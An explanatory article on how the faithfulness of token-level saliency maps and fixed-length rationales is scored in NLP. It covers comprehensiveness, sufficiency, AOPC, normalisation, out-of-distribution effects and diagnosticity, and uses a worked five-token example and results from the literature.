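# Scoring the faithfulness of explanations: all input tokens or a fixed-length rationale

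## What are saliency maps and rationales, and what makes them faithful?

A saliency map shows how much each word of a text mattered to a model's prediction, usually by shading the words. A rationale is a selection of words from the text, offered as an explanation of the prediction. Both come from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the output of machine-learning models open to inspection. When a classifier labels a film review negative, for example, they are meant to show the user which parts of the review the label was based on.

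Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attribution method gives each input token a number, its attribution score, for its importance to a single prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts these methods into several families. Gradient methods compute how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token inside the model. Attention methods reuse the weights with which a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, combines information from different tokens. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace tokens and measure how much the output changes. LIME and Shapley methods are common relatives of perturbation methods. LIME makes many altered copies of the text, fits a simple linear model to the language model's predictions on them, and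 uses the linear model's coefficients as scores. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding a token over many combinations of the other tokens.

A saliency map shades every token in a text by its score. To turn the scores into a rationale, one chooses a length k and keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens. If k is set to 20 per cent of the text, a 300-token abstract yields a 60-token rationale. This discards the scores of the tokens below the cut and the differences in score among those above it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) used this conversion in a benchmark of seven datasets for which human annotators had marked the passages that supported each answer. It set k for each dataset to the average length of the human rationales.

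Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four saliency maps for one film-review sentence and one classifier built on the language model BERT. One gradient method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and a second gradient method gave it the lowest, and a third gradient method put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on famous names could not tell from these maps whether it did.

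Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example in which the output is 1 − e^(−5x) and the feature x is 1. Setting x to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, so a perturbation method scores the feature as nearly the whole of the prediction. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, with a slope of only 0.034, so a plain gradient method scores the same feature as almost irrelevant. Both scores are correct, but the first measures the effect of removing the feature and the second measures the effect of changing it slightly. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heat map should publish the assumptions with it.

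### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two standards that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, which for token scores means what the prediction depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it convinces the judge even though the model made its prediction on other grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case.

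An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve. But none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer, because the system picks the tokens at random.

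DeYoung and colleagues found a milder version of this gap in real scores when they compared attention with LIME on film reviews. For plausibility, they measured how well each method's token ranking matched the passages that annotators had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attention reached 0.417 and LIME 0.280, while random scores reached 0.259. For faithfulness, they removed the top-ranked tokens and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class. LIME did better here, with an average fall of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. So attention's ranking matched the annotators' passages better, but the prediction depended less on the tokens it ranked highest. This pattern did not hold on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, where LIME beat attention on both measures.

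Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the same distinction that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with human annotations has the same problem, since annotators mark what *should* decide the answer. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show the bad reason for it, but annotators asked to support the right answer will not have marked that reason.

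Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Many earlier papers had tried to show that a method was unfaithful by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expected such attempts to keep succeeding, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of when a method is faithful enough to use, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. The scores that later researchers built are attempts at such a graded measure. A graded measure has to weigh different kinds of error against one another, which a yes-or-no test can avoid.

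### Why there is no answer key

Nobody can grade an attribution for a real model on real text by comparing it with the correct one, because nobody has the correct one. Engineers can inspect every weight in a network, but the weights don't list how much each token mattered. The correct attribution also depends on the particular network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, points out that a trained model may rely on shortcuts that no human observer would think of, so the right explanation cannot be written down in advance. Text classifiers also use shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite work on BERT models trained on film reviews, which learned to ignore most of the review whenever it contained a phrase such as "3 out of 10". An annotator who marked the reviewer's complaints about the plot would have given the wrong explanation of the model's prediction,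 even though those complaints are a good reason for the label.

Researchers can get round this by adding tokens that they know determine the label. Bastings and colleagues added synthetic examples to ordinary datasets, making each dataset 20 per cent larger. Each synthetic example contained special tokens that occurred nowhere in the original data and that alone determined its label. BERT models trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7 per cent on test sets where only these tokens indicated the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The added tokens therefore had to be the most important ones, so a faithful method had to rank them first. Some of the most popular configurations of attribution methods did poorly at this, even when the rule linking the tokens to the label was simple.

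The planted answer is only one or two tokens per text, though, and Bastings and colleagues checked whether those tokens ranked at or near the top. There are no correct scores for the remaining tokens, so the test can show that a method finds the main cause of a prediction, but not that the rest of its saliency map is right. Outside such experiments, researchers rely on indirect tests, which Sun notes rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

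### The dispute over what to score

The usual indirect test reduces an attribution to a rationale of its top k tokens and measures how the predicted probability changes when those tokens are removed (comprehensiveness) or when only they remain (sufficiency). Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, objected that this test treats all tokens in the rationale alike and ignores the scores of the rest. In their example, two attributions rank "like" and "movie" as the top two tokens but score them differently, yet the test gives both attributions the same result. They proposed scoring the whole input by soft erasure, which randomly masks each token's representation in proportion to its attribution score. They argued that the choice between showing a few tokens and a full saliency map "should only serve practical purposes" and has no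 bearing on which method is most faithful. Sun (2026) still describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the common tests. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, object that soft scores can rise merely because a method's attribution scores are larger on average.

### A five-token example

A very small model makes it possible to compare the two ways of scoring on a case where the right answer is available. Take a text of five tokens, t1 to t5. With no tokens present, the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.20. Each token that is present adds a fixed contribution c, so that for any set S of tokens

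p(S) = 0.20 + the sum of c over the tokens in S.

The contributions are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. They add up to 0.75, so the full text gets a probability of 0.95. There are three candidate attributions for this prediction.

| Token | Contribution c | Attribution A | Attribution B | Attribution C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| t2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| t3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
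| t4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| t5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Attribution A is correct because it equals the contributions. Removing t3, for instance, lowers the probability by exactly 0.10 whichever other tokens are present, so its contribution is unambiguous. Shapley values give the same answer, since they equal the contributions of the individual features when a model is additive (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024, *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*).

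Attribution B swaps the scores of the two most important tokens and scores the rest correctly. Attribution C scores those two tokens correctly but swaps the scores of two less important ones, t3, which added 0.10, and t5, which added nothing. With k = 2, all three attributions yield the same rationale, t1 and t2.

Completeness cannot separate A, B and C either. Sarpong and Commey list it among the standard axioms for attributions. It says that the scores should add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Here the difference between the full text and the empty text is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and A, B and C each add up to 0.75. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Transparent AI* that LIME often fails a requirement of this kind.

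Whether B or C is less faithful depends on the measure. The absolute errors in the scores add up to 0.40 for B and 0.20 for C, which makes B worse. But B has only one pair of tokens in the wrong order, while C has three (t3 with t4, t3 with t5, and t4 with t5), which makes C worse by that count. B's errors matter more to someone who will read only the first token or two, while C's matter more to someone who wants to know whether t5 played any part in the prediction.

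The example satisfies what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They describe it as an assumption that others rely on, and do not endorse it. Real language models are not additive. In the phrase "3 out of 10", the token "3" alone does not signal a bad review, so its contribution depends on its neighbours. Leemann and colleagues prove that the problem comes from the design of transformers. Their proof uses a text that repeats a single token. Because the attention weights always add up to one, the network averages identical vectors and produces the same output for five copies as for one, whereas the output of an additive model would change with every copy. The proof leaves out the position signals that practical models add to each token, but in experiments they found the same mismatch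 in models that have these signals.

The simplification makes poor results easier to interpret. A real classifier may behave erratically when an experimenter deletes half the words of a sentence, because it was not trained on such texts, and it is then hard to tell whether a poor result is due to the attribution or to the damaged text. The additive model gives a definite probability for every subset of its five tokens, and its tokens do not interact. If A and B, or A and C, receive the same faithfulness score, the cause must therefore be how the score uses the attribution, rather than damaged text or interaction between tokens.

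## How is faithfulness scored on a rationale of fixed length?

The usual tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from the ERASER benchmark. If p is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text x, and r is the rationale, DeYoung and colleagues define the two scores as

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r).

A large comprehensiveness means the model became much less confident in its prediction without the rationale. A small sufficiency means the model was almost as confident with the rationale alone as with the full input. Either score can be negative. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, LIME's rationales had an average sufficiency of −0.154, so the model was on average more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole article.

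A rationale can score high on sufficiency but low on comprehensiveness when the text contains the same evidence twice. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give the example of a Wikipedia comment with two insults, of which the annotator marked one. The marked insult was fully sufficient for the model to detect a personal attack, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.001 because removing it left the other insult in the text.

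For an attribution, r is its top k tokens. In the five-token example with k = 2, r is t1 and t2 for A, B and C. Without these tokens the probability is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. With only these tokens it is 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. All three attributions get the same two scores, although only A is exactly right.

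For any model and any text, two attributions with the same top-k set always get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because the formulas contain r but not the attribution scores. Of the 120 ways to rank five tokens, 12 put t1 and t2 in the top two places. All 12 get the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency possible at k = 2, including C's ranking, which puts the useless token t5 third.

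### Where k comes from

ERASER sets k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, which varies widely. Annotators marked about 1 per cent of the text in full-length reports of clinical trials, 9 per cent in film reviews, 20 per cent in the fact-checking dataset FEVER and 27 per cent in the sentence pairs of e-SNLI. Comprehensiveness then measures how much the prediction changes when the model loses as many tokens as annotators marked on average.

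DeYoung and colleagues favor the approach because it is simple and takes little computation. Most of the computation in any such test goes into forward passes, meaning runs of the model on one text. One alternative removes each token in turn and checks whether the resulting changes match the attribution scores. For a film review of average length, 774 tokens, that takes 774 passes on altered texts, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency take one each. Another alternative counts how many top-ranked tokens the experimenter has to erase before the predicted class changes, which can also take many passes. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that someone has to pick a threshold for their method.

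The human average is a strange threshold for a test of faithfulness because it reflects how much evidence people mark, and a model may depend on far less. A classifier that relies on the phrase "3 out of 10" uses four words, while 9 per cent of an average film review is about 70 tokens. The average also depends on the instructions to the annotators. When DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in a set of film reviews, the annotators marked 19 per cent of the text, compared with 7 per cent in the ordinary validation set. A single average can also suit none of the texts it covers. In the Wikipedia comments that Carton and colleagues studied, annotators marked about 35 per cent of the words in personal attacks but less than 5 per cent in harmless comments, which contain almost nothing to mark.

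*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) adds two practical objections. Many datasets have no human rationales from which to compute an average length, and a k that varies by dataset makes scores incomparable between datasets. A fixed percentage, such as the top 10 per cent of tokens used in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024), avoids the first problem. A fixed count is simpler still, and some researchers remove only the highest-scoring token.

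Comparisons between different types of explanation need a further adjustment. Sun compares explanations made of single tokens with explanations made of longer spans. The top k spans usually contain more tokens than the top k single tokens, so removing them would have a larger effect for that reason alone. Sun therefore counts the tokens in the top spans of each text and selects the same number of single tokens.

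### Normalised scores

Raw scores also depend on what the model predicts when it has no evidence at all. Carton and colleagues found that their classifier labelled an empty text as harmless. For a harmless comment, an empty rationale therefore looked almost perfectly sufficient, although it explained nothing. To correct for this they measured the null difference, N, which is the fall in probability from the full text to an empty one:

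N = max(0, p(x) − p(empty text)).

They also replaced negative differences with zero and reversed the direction of sufficiency, so that a higher value is better on both scores. With these changes, the normalised versions are

normalised sufficiency = (S − (1 − N)) / N, where S = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r))

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without r)) / N.

Carton and colleagues clip both results to lie between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the rationale does no better than an empty one, and a score of 1 means it accounts for the whole difference between the full text and no text. In the five-token example, N is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. S is 0.85, so normalised sufficiency is (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.80, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Both equal the rationale's share of the total contribution. The two scores agree because the model is additive, and they would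 differ on the comment with two insults. Normalisation leaves A, B and C tied because N depends only on the model and the text.

When Carton and colleagues applied the correction to real data, using human rationales and the language model RoBERTa, it changed some conclusions but not others. The apparently high sufficiency of rationales for harmless comments fell sharply. In FEVER, removing the rationale had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. Normalisation largely closed that gap, which suggests that it came from the model's bias towards one answer. Similar gaps between classes remained in film reviews and in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. Before normalisation, human rationales had also been less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler and less accurate models on five of six datasets. Carton and colleagues warn against comparing such scores across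 models without care.

### Averaging over several lengths

DeYoung and colleagues also offer a version that does not rest on a single k. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, repeats the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averages the results:

AOPC comprehensiveness = the mean, over q = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, of p(x) − p(x without its top q per cent).

AOPC sufficiency is the same average with the top q per cent kept instead of removed. DeYoung and colleagues adapted the idea from tests of saliency maps for images, and used percentages because their texts differ so much in length. Their formula divides by six, apparently to count the whole text as a starting point. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, divide by five, so figures from different papers may differ by a constant factor.

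The falls in probability for film reviews in the previous section, where LIME clearly beat attention, are AOPC comprehensiveness scores. Random token scores reached only 0.058 on that measure. On sufficiency, the two methods were almost level at 0.093 and 0.097, and random token scores did much worse at 0.330. So one method can clearly beat another on one of these measures and hardly differ from it on the other.

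AOPC uses more of the ranking than a single cut does, and it can separate A from B if one of its bins ends after the first token. But it still depends only on which tokens fall into which bin. In a text of 100 tokens, the cuts come after ranks 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, so swapping the tokens at ranks 21 and 50 or reordering the bottom half does not change the score. In very short texts, some bins coincide. An average e-SNLI pair has 16 tokens, so 1 and 5 per cent of it are both less than one token.

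The sizes of the attribution scores don't affect AOPC either. Suppose a fourth attribution gave the five tokens scores of 0.70, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. These add up to 0.75 and rank the tokens exactly as A does, so it would match A on AOPC with any set of bins. Yet its scores would imply that t1 mattered 35 times as much as t2, when the true ratio is 2 to 1.

AOPC weights each token according to its bin. The top 1 per cent of tokens are in all five removals, while tokens between the 20 and 50 per cent marks are in only one. For an additive model, AOPC comprehensiveness is therefore a weighted sum of the tokens' true contributions, with weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the successive bins and 0 for the bottom half. These weights are the same whether an attribution method scores its first token slightly or far above its second.

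### Erased text is unlike training text

All these scores require the model to process texts that nobody would write. In an example from Hsia and colleagues, the short review "I like this movie. The acting is great." becomes "I this movie. The" without its rationale. The model's confidence may then fall because the text is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem, because the altered text does not come from the distribution the model was trained on.

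There is direct evidence of this problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, replaced every token with a mask symbol, which leaves only the length of the text as information. A model that handled such input sensibly would do at least as well as always guessing the most common class, but RoBERTa models with ordinary training did worse. Carton and colleagues trained models on rationales alone. On four of six datasets, these models classified rationales more accurately than models trained on full texts did, with a significant gain on e-SNLI. Those rationales had therefore seemed insufficient partly because the input was unfamiliar to the models trained on full texts.

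The result also depends on what replaces the erased tokens. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods for images and found that their ranking changed with the replacement, such as black pixels, blur or noise. They proved that this can happen even for a linear model, where setting the removed features to zero makes one group of methods optimal and adding uniform noise makes another group optimal. They also found that existing replacements that removed more information produced less natural images. *ICE* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for language models. Filling the gaps with tokens retrieved from similar text makes the input more natural, but the new tokens may carry some of the evidence that the experimenter meant to remove.

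Hsia and colleagues showed how far a model builder could exploit the problem. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an original text, a rationale on its own, or a text without its rationale. They then wrapped it around an existing classifier, so that the predicted class got full confidence when the input was a rationale and zero confidence when the input was a text without its rationale. Predictions on original texts and the explanations stayed practically the same, but on film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.01 to 0.65 even for randomly chosen tokens.

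This shows that a high score does not prove that an explanation is faithful, especially when the same people build the model and report the score. It does not show that scores for ordinary classifiers are inflated, because those classifiers have no such detector. Comparisons between attribution methods on one unmodified model are less exposed to this trick, but strange text can still affect them in unintended ways.

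### Training the model on masked text

One early remedy, from research on images, was to remove the supposedly important features from the training data and retrain the model before testing it. Madsen and colleagues list three objections: retraining for every attribution method takes a lot of computation, the pattern of removed features can reveal the correct label, and the test applies to a new model when the user wanted an explanation of the old one.

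Madsen and colleagues propose preparing the model once, before anyone explains it, to handle any amount of missing text. During fine-tuning, the last stage of training on a particular task, they leave half of each batch of texts intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100 per cent, in each of the other texts. On 16 classification datasets this did not reduce performance on ordinary texts, although training took about twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic datasets. They also tested statistically whether the model's internal activations on masked texts looked like those on familiar input. Masked texts passed this test consistently only after the special fine-tuning.

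With such a model, they mask the top-ranked tokens in steps, for example 10 per cent of the text at a time, and recompute the attribution after each step. If the attribution method is faithful, this should reduce performance more than random masking does. On SST-2, a dataset of short film-review excerpts, the area between the two performance curves was 51.6 per cent for a method that masks each token in turn and 12.2 per cent for a plain gradient method. One variant that multiplies gradients by inputs scored −3.7 per cent, which is worse than random. The masking method's high score is partly expected because the test also masks tokens.

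The remedy works for masked language models such as RoBERTa, whose original training already involved filling in masked tokens. Madsen and colleagues leave models that generate text from left to right, the type behind current chatbots, to future work. The remedy also cannot assess a model already in use unless the owner fine-tunes it again, which changes the model. Hsia and colleagues warn more generally that training on masked text does not prevent an explainer from gaming a test. In EVAL-X, a separate evaluator model trains on randomly masked texts, but they found that an explainer could still get the best possible score by choosing tokens that act as a code for the label.

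In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine masked fine-tuning with a limit on how much the test removes. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fixed share of randomly chosen elements missing. In the test, they remove a random part of the rationale but never exceed that share, so the copy never sees inputs with more missing than in training. To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to a good attribution. Noisier attributions should rank lower, so the correct order was known in advance.

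In one experiment on images, the ordinary removal test ranked the attributions in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Its rank correlation was 0.81 on a scale where −1 is ideal, while F-Fidelity's was −0.60. F-Fidelity lost this advantage on text, where the ordinary test already recovered the correct order almost perfectly for an LSTM, an older type of network, on SST-2. The out-of-distribution problem may matter less for some text classifiers than the image results suggest, though telling a good attribution from a noisy copy is easier than telling two good attributions apart. F-Fidelity also starts from a top-ranked set, so it would not distinguish A, B and C at k = 2.

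Zaman and Belinkov evaluate attribution methods without erasing tokens, so the model sees only natural text. They give a multilingual model a sentence pair and its translation, and check how closely an attribution method's scores for all aligned words match across the two languages. The best method reached an average rank correlation of 0.72. LIME, which did well on faithfulness across most of the ERASER datasets, reached only 0.04. The data and models differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other. The translation test also measures a different property, consistency between similar inputs. Madsen and colleagues object that a model may rely on different cues in different languages, in which case faithful attributions should differ too.

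### Testing the scores against random attributions

With so many possible tests, researchers need a way to choose among them. Chan and colleagues proposed diagnosticity, the probability that a faithfulness score prefers the more faithful of two attributions:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v).

Since there is no ground truth for real attributions, Chan and colleagues compared them with random ones. In each pair, u came from LIME, a gradient method or a method that omits one word at a time, and v gave each token a random number between 0 and 1. They proved that if u is more faithful than v with probability above 1 − ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN).

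| Score | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, CNN (%) | Forward passes per IMDB film review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (AOPC) | Fall in probability without the top tokens | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency (AOPC) | Fall in probability with only the top tokens | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between attribution scores and probability as top tokens accumulate | 73.3 | 74.9 | 193 |
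| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | Share of tokens to remove before the class changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 79 |
| Correlation | Correlation between attribution scores and the effect of removing tokens | 66.9 | 71.0 | 193 |
| Decision flip, top token | Whether the class changes without the top token | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest diagnosticity on average and needed few forward passes. The figure for the top-token test is very low mostly because removing one token seldom changes the predicted class, so the real and the random attribution usually tie at 0.

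Although monotonicity placed third, it deserves more attention because it uses the attribution scores of all the tokens. In the five-token example, it scores A at 0.998, B at 0.965 and C at 0.984, so it separates all three and puts the correct attribution first. Its diagnosticity was close to that of sufficiency. Its drawback is that it needs one forward pass per token.

The example also shows that a score with high diagnosticity can detect a worthless attribution but may not help someone choose between two reasonable methods. At k = 2, a random attribution selects t1 and t2 one time in ten, and every other pair of tokens has a comprehensiveness below 0.60. A, B and C therefore each score higher than a random attribution 90 per cent of the time. Comprehensiveness at k = 2 has a diagnosticity of 0.90 for each of them, although it cannot tell them apart. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness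 Metrics* (2025) replaces the random attribution with a more controlled comparison, by editing models so that researchers know which explanation is faithful, but it does so for explanations written in ordinary sentences.

Diagnosticity also varies with the set-up. Zhao and Aletras measured it for the normalised AOPC scores on four datasets and found averages of 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Both are below one half and well below the figures of Chan and colleagues. The two studies used different attribution methods and partly different datasets. The normalised formulas may also have contributed, because they set every negative difference to zero. If two attributions both score zero, they tie, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure to prefer the real one.

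### Fixed-length scoring in 2026

These tests are still used despite the out-of-distribution problem and the loss of information below the cut. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations, computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies the top-k versions to six models, alongside two other tests. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also defines both scores at a given k. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy of attribution methods lists this kind of removal as one of several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness.

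In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) adapt the procedure to models that generate text. They replace the probability of a class with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. They leave the words in place and set the selected tokens' value vectors, which carry information between tokens, to zero in every layer. They still select a preset share of tokens from the top or bottom of the ranking.

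*DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top k tokens with blank space and records the fall in accuracy and confidence. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful posts, the explanation method Integrated Gradients scored well because it found the explicit slurs, and replacing them caused large falls in accuracy. But according to *DMDIntel*, the method often focused on those words and overlooked less explicit ones that also mattered in context.

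## Does the verdict change with the length chosen?

The verdict changes with the length chosen in the five-token example. Attribution B swaps the scores of the two most important tokens, and C swaps the scores of two minor ones. They tie at k = 2, but C looks more faithful at k = 1 and B does at k = 3. The table gives the comprehensiveness of each attribution's top k tokens and the average over all possible selections of k tokens.

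| k | A | B | C | Average selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

At k = 1, C removes t1, which contributes 0.40, while B removes t2, which contributes 0.20. At k = 3, B removes the three tokens that matter most, though in the wrong order, while C's three include t5, which contributes nothing. Sufficiency gives the same verdicts, because in this additive model it always equals 0.75 minus comprehensiveness.

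Two researchers who each tested at a different one of these two lengths would reach opposite conclusions about B and C, and neither would have made a mistake. No single length shows that A is the best of the three, because A ties with C at k = 1, with B at k = 3 and k = 4, and with both at k = 2 and k = 5.

Researchers choose different lengths. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists earlier studies that set the length k to 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 or 11 tokens.

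### Random rationales of the same length

Comprehensiveness rises with k even for tokens picked at random, as the last column of the table shows. A score of 0.60 is the best possible at k = 2 but only average at k = 4. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score for the same number of random tokens.

*ICE* compares the rationale with random sets of the same number of tokens. It deletes all the text except the rationale and computes how much of the prediction remains, on a scale from 0 for an empty text to 1 for the full text. It then does the same for 50 random sets. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the rationale scores higher than, so a rate near 50 per cent means that the attribution method did no better than chance.

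In one example, a model gives the positive class a score of 0.78 for the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 0.50 for an empty text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the rationale preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 of the prediction. If it beats 46 of the 50 random sets, its win rate is 92 per cent. Sun also uses a random baseline, but matches its size to the average number of tokens removed across the dataset instead of the number removed from each text.

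Comparing explanations with random selections often changes the conclusion. *ICE* applied raw scores and win rates to the written reasoning steps of ten large models, counting a raw score above 0.5 or a win rate above 55 per cent as a pass. The two measures disagreed about comprehensiveness in 44 per cent of cases, and in 92 per cent of those disagreements only the raw score passed. In one case comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19 per cent, so removing random steps usually did at least as much damage. The cut-offs are arbitrary and these results concern reasoning steps, but results for single tokens were also poor. On English texts, win rates fell below 50 per cent in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. In some film reviews, the gradient method ranked "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous".

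Matching the length removes the automatic rise in scores, but the verdict can still change with k. In the five-token example, suppose each attribution is compared with every possible selection of k tokens, and a tie counts as a failure to win. At k = 1, C has a win rate of 80 per cent and B has 60 per cent, but at k = 3, B has 90 per cent and C has 70 per cent. At k = 4, C does no better than chance, beating two of the five selections and losing to two others, even though it ranks the two most important tokens correctly.

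*ICE* also measured win rates at five lengths for two fairly small language models, GPT-2 and LFM2, on German and French texts. The lengths are percentages of the text, and the figures are win rates in per cent.

| Model and language | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, German | Attention | 47.2 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| GPT-2, German | Gradient | 54.5 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 42.0 |
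| LFM2, German | Attention | 42.2 | 52.3 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 55.2 |
| LFM2, German | Gradient | 50.9 | 47.0 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-2, French | Attention | 48.1 | 49.0 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| GPT-2, French | Gradient | 48.7 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| LFM2, French | Attention | 76.6 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| LFM2, French | Gradient | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 78.1 |

For GPT-2 on German, the gradient method leads by 7 points at a length of 10 per cent, but attention leads by 25 points at 50 per cent. The order of the two methods also changes with length for LFM2 in both languages. It stays the same only for GPT-2 on French, where both methods are close to chance at every length.

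Some of these changes may be noise. The 95 per cent intervals that *ICE* gives for other win rates extend about 2 to 6 points on either side. By that standard, attention's lead at 50 per cent on German is clear, but gradient's lead at 10 per cent is less certain. The win rates themselves are also in doubt, because at a length of 20 per cent the main results give attention 15.8 per cent for GPT-2 on French, while the table above gives 49.0. These results are good evidence that length can matter, but they don't reliably show how much it usually does.

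The same paper compared four attribution methods on the older model BERT, at a single length and by the area under the sufficiency curve across lengths. On MultiRC, attention ranked first at the single length (0.103, against 0.079 for gradient), but gradient ranked first across lengths (0.123, against 0.098 for attention). On long film reviews, gradient led attention at the single length (0.519 to 0.385), but the two tied across lengths. On the short excerpts of SST-2, LIME ranked first on both measures.

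Length is one of several settings that can change the result. With the length held at 20 per cent, *ICE* replaced the unselected tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them. For attention on e-SNLI with the model Llama 3.2, this lowered the win rate from 86.4 to 42.6 per cent. Rewording the prompt reversed the ranking of attention and gradient for GPT-2 on SST-2.

### Rising scores and falling diagnosticity

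Zhao and Aletras examined normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency at individual rationale lengths on four datasets, for five attribution methods and for random scores. Both measures tended to rise with length, even for random scores. The main exception was Evidence Inference, a set of clinical trial abstracts averaging 363 words, where comprehensiveness changed little. Zhao and Aletras suggest that removing 2 per cent of such an abstract, about six tokens, may already remove everything relevant to the task.

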